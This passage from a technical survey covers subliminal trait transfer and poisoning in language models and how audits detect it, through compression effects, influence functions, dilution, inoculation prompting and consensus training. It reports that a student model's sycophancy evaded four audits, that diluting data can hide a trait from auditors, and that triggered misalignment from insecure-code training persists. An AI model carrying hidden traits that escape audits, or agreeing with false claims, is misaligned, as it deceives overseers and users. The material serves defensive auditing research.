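Whether an audit can work may depend on whether a trait passes through the output rows (the lists of weights that score each token) or through the rest of the network (the body). *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) compares three cases.

The first is the digit classifier from the experiments on soft labels, whose student learns from meaningless outputs on noise. Before training a student, Madl computed

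coverage = cos(d₀, u_T)

where d₀ is the student's first training step and u_T the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it learned the digits. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's eventual accuracy. In this setting, one can predict the transfer in advance, though only with access to the teacher's weights.

In the second case, Madl trained a teacher language model to favour a single word, such as "seven", then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every other word on random text. The student's probability of "seven" still rose from about 0.007% to about 50%, because the output row for "seven" is similar to those for "eight", "nine" and "six", whose probabilities the student did learn. When Madl removed this overlap from the row for "seven", the word's probability fell below 0.1%. An edit of the same size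 in random directions had no effect.

Token entanglement therefore explains this case well, though it explained little of the transfer between related colours and animals. It also contributed when a teacher with a favourite digit wrote number lists, but the student's probability for that digit reached only 1.7%. Coverage isn't a reliable guide to traits that transfer this way, because they don't depend on shared starting weights. An auditor can detect these traits after training by looking for words that have become unusually probable.

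The third case is sycophancy. A student acquired about 63% of its teacher's tendency to agree with false claims, although the training loss left out the words that mark agreement or correction. The tendency was mostly in the body, and four audits failed to detect it in two model families. Sycophancy has no single word to scan for, so an auditor using a word scan could declare a sycophantic model clean. However, Madl's students learned by imitating a teacher's probabilities, not from preference pairs.

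### Compression after the audit

Developers often compress a model before release by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) tested how this affects a Qwen model's preference for pandas. They trained two student models on number lists from a teacher model that preferred pandas, and two on the same teacher's ordinary replies that mentioned pandas. They then compressed all four students with two common 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4. The table shows the probability of answering "panda" for each pair of students, and the average for two controls trained on a neutral teacher's number lists.

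| Training data | 16 bits | 4 bits, HQQ | 4 bits, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 53.1% and 55.8% | 60.9% and 66.9% | 27.9% and 29.5% |
| Replies about pandas | 50.8% and 51.2% | 50.0% and 51.6% | 53.0% and 51.3% |
| Neutral number lists | 17.3% | 16.9% | 18.1% |

Both methods rounded the weights by about the same amount overall, so the difference between them depends on which weights are rounded up and which are rounded down. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's rounding errors within small groups of weights, the gap between students and controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size. Compressing to 8 bits changed little.

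The model's internals changed little despite these swings. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, and under HQQ the activation direction that training added kept up to 98% of its strength. An auditor comparing activations could therefore find the panda direction without learning how often the compressed model will name pandas.

The results cover one model and one animal. The students trained on replies about pandas also learned much faster, so the researchers stopped their training early to match the other students' level of preference. This shorter training may explain part of their stability. Even so, testing the compressed model directly is an easy precaution.

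### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Once an audit finds a trait, the developer needs to know which data caused it. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if someone removed an example and retrained it. Suppose training has minimised the average loss over n examples. Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the weights. Removing example i then shifts the weights by about

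(1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ_i

and changes any measure f of the model's behaviour by about

(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ_i

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the weights. To this approximation, the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of its members.

Developers usually rank the examples by these estimates and read the top of the list, which can be misleading when the signal is diffuse. Suppose the influence of each pair in the first section's made-up dataset is proportional to its trait score. The 20 salient pairs would come first, with scores of 5, because the highest of the 10,000 faint scores would typically be about 3.9. Removing these 20 pairs would leave five-sixths of the total push, but a developer who read only the top of the list might conclude that they caused the trait.

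Removing similar examples one at a time also understates their combined effect. Suppose that in a simple regression, 100 identical examples pull a weight toward 1, and a penalty pulls it toward 0 with the strength of one example. The weight settles at 100/101, or about 0.99. Removing one example lowers it by only about 0.0001, so the 100 separate effects add up to about 0.01. Removing all 100 lowers it by 0.99, about 100 times that sum.

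Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing groups of training examples in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. The estimates correlated well with the real effects but were often far off in size, and the researchers' theory showed that the correlation isn't guaranteed. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that influence was typically spread over many training sequences, so a handful of them would not explain a behaviour.

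In their 2025 study of leaderboards, Huang and colleagues checked a related estimate by removing the votes. Someone tracing a diffuse trait needs a similar check. For example, they could add up the estimated influence of all the pairs that one judge labelled, and retrain without those pairs if the total stands out. Retraining a language model takes far more compute than recalculating a leaderboard, so a developer could test only a few groups of pairs this way.

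### Changing the teacher or diluting the data

Removing the source works if the developer can find it, as OpenAI did with the reward behind the goblins. Other measures are meant to prevent a trait from being passed on.

Developers can use a teacher or judge built on a different base model from the student. In the experiments described earlier, this usually stopped transfer through number lists and greatly weakened it through LLS pairs. However, it means giving up a related teacher that may be better at the task. Hu and colleagues also point out that traits can still pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they do in most preference datasets.

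Diluting a dataset with clean data can weaken a general trait but also make it harder to find. Minder and colleagues trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts made the traces in the activations much weaker. When the two kinds of text were equally common, no auditing agent averaged more than two points out of five.

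Diluting the data also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well, but the effect on the Qwen and Gemma models was much smaller. A developer who dilutes a dataset can therefore hide a trait from this kind of audit without removing much of it, and may also weaken what the data was meant to teach. Dilution does little against behaviour tied to a trigger that the clean data doesn't contain, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

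### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that takes little extra work in *Inoculation Prompting*. During fine-tuning, the developer uses a system prompt to request the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt before people use the model. The student doesn't have to change its default behaviour to fit the data, because the prompt already produces the trait. Tan and colleagues reported that their models showed the trait much less once the prompt was removed.

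If the teacher and student are the same model, and the developer adds the teacher's system prompt when training the student on the teacher's number lists, the student already gives the same probabilities as the teacher. The average training step is therefore exactly zero.

This argument doesn't apply directly to DPO. If the prompt is present for both the student and the reference model, ρ still starts at zero and every pair pushes at full strength. If the developer computes the reference probabilities without the prompt, ρ starts at the pair's LLS score before division by length. A pair that favours the trait then pushes less from the start, though the reduction may be slight if β is small.

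Egan and colleagues note that the developer has to know the trait to write the prompt. The trait may also return when a user's prompt resembles the training prompt, as misalignment did in the insecure-code models.

### Consensus across datasets

A developer who doesn't know the trait can compare several datasets collected for the same task. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a separate teacher on each dataset, has the teachers jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and trains a fresh student on those answers. The student should keep the skills that all the datasets teach and lose the quirks of any single dataset.

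Narang and colleagues take the lowest probability that any teacher gives each word, then rescale the results for all words so that they sum to 1. If one teacher gives the word "panda" a probability of 40% and another gives it 10%, the combined value is 10% before rescaling. Averaging would give 25%, which keeps part of the first teacher's bias.

A second rule compares each teacher with the base model π₀. If every teacher makes a word more likely, the score before rescaling is

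π₀ + the smallest of the teachers' increases

and if every teacher makes it less likely, the rule applies the smallest decrease. If they disagree on the direction, the word keeps its base probability.

Narang and colleagues tested the second rule on two datasets that both trained a Qwen model to end its answers with a joke. One dataset also contained number lists from a teacher model that favored pandas, and the other contained lists from a teacher that favored eagles. The final student ended 86.2% of its answers with a joke, but it named pandas or eagles only 0.55 percentage points more often than the base model did.

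In another test, three of four teachers had learned from harmful medical advice. The student still gave bad medical answers at most 5.0% of the time and kept the skill that all four datasets taught. However, the datasets all used the same examples of the skill, which real vendors' datasets wouldn't.

The developer has to fine-tune every teacher and run all of them for each token of the new answers, though the final student needs no more compute to run than an ordinary model. Requiring all the teachers to agree can also remove a useful skill that one dataset lacks. When three of four datasets taught the joke, the minimum rule eliminated it. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored it in 104 of 128 answers. But in the medical test, relaxing the rule in the same way produced 36 bad answers out of 80 when three teachers had learned from harmful advice.

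Agreement between teachers doesn't protect against a bias that their datasets share. If the same judge labelled all the datasets, every teacher would learn that judge's bias and pass it on to the student. Narang and colleagues trained their models only by imitation, so it is also unknown how well the method would work with preference pairs, even if they came from unrelated judges.
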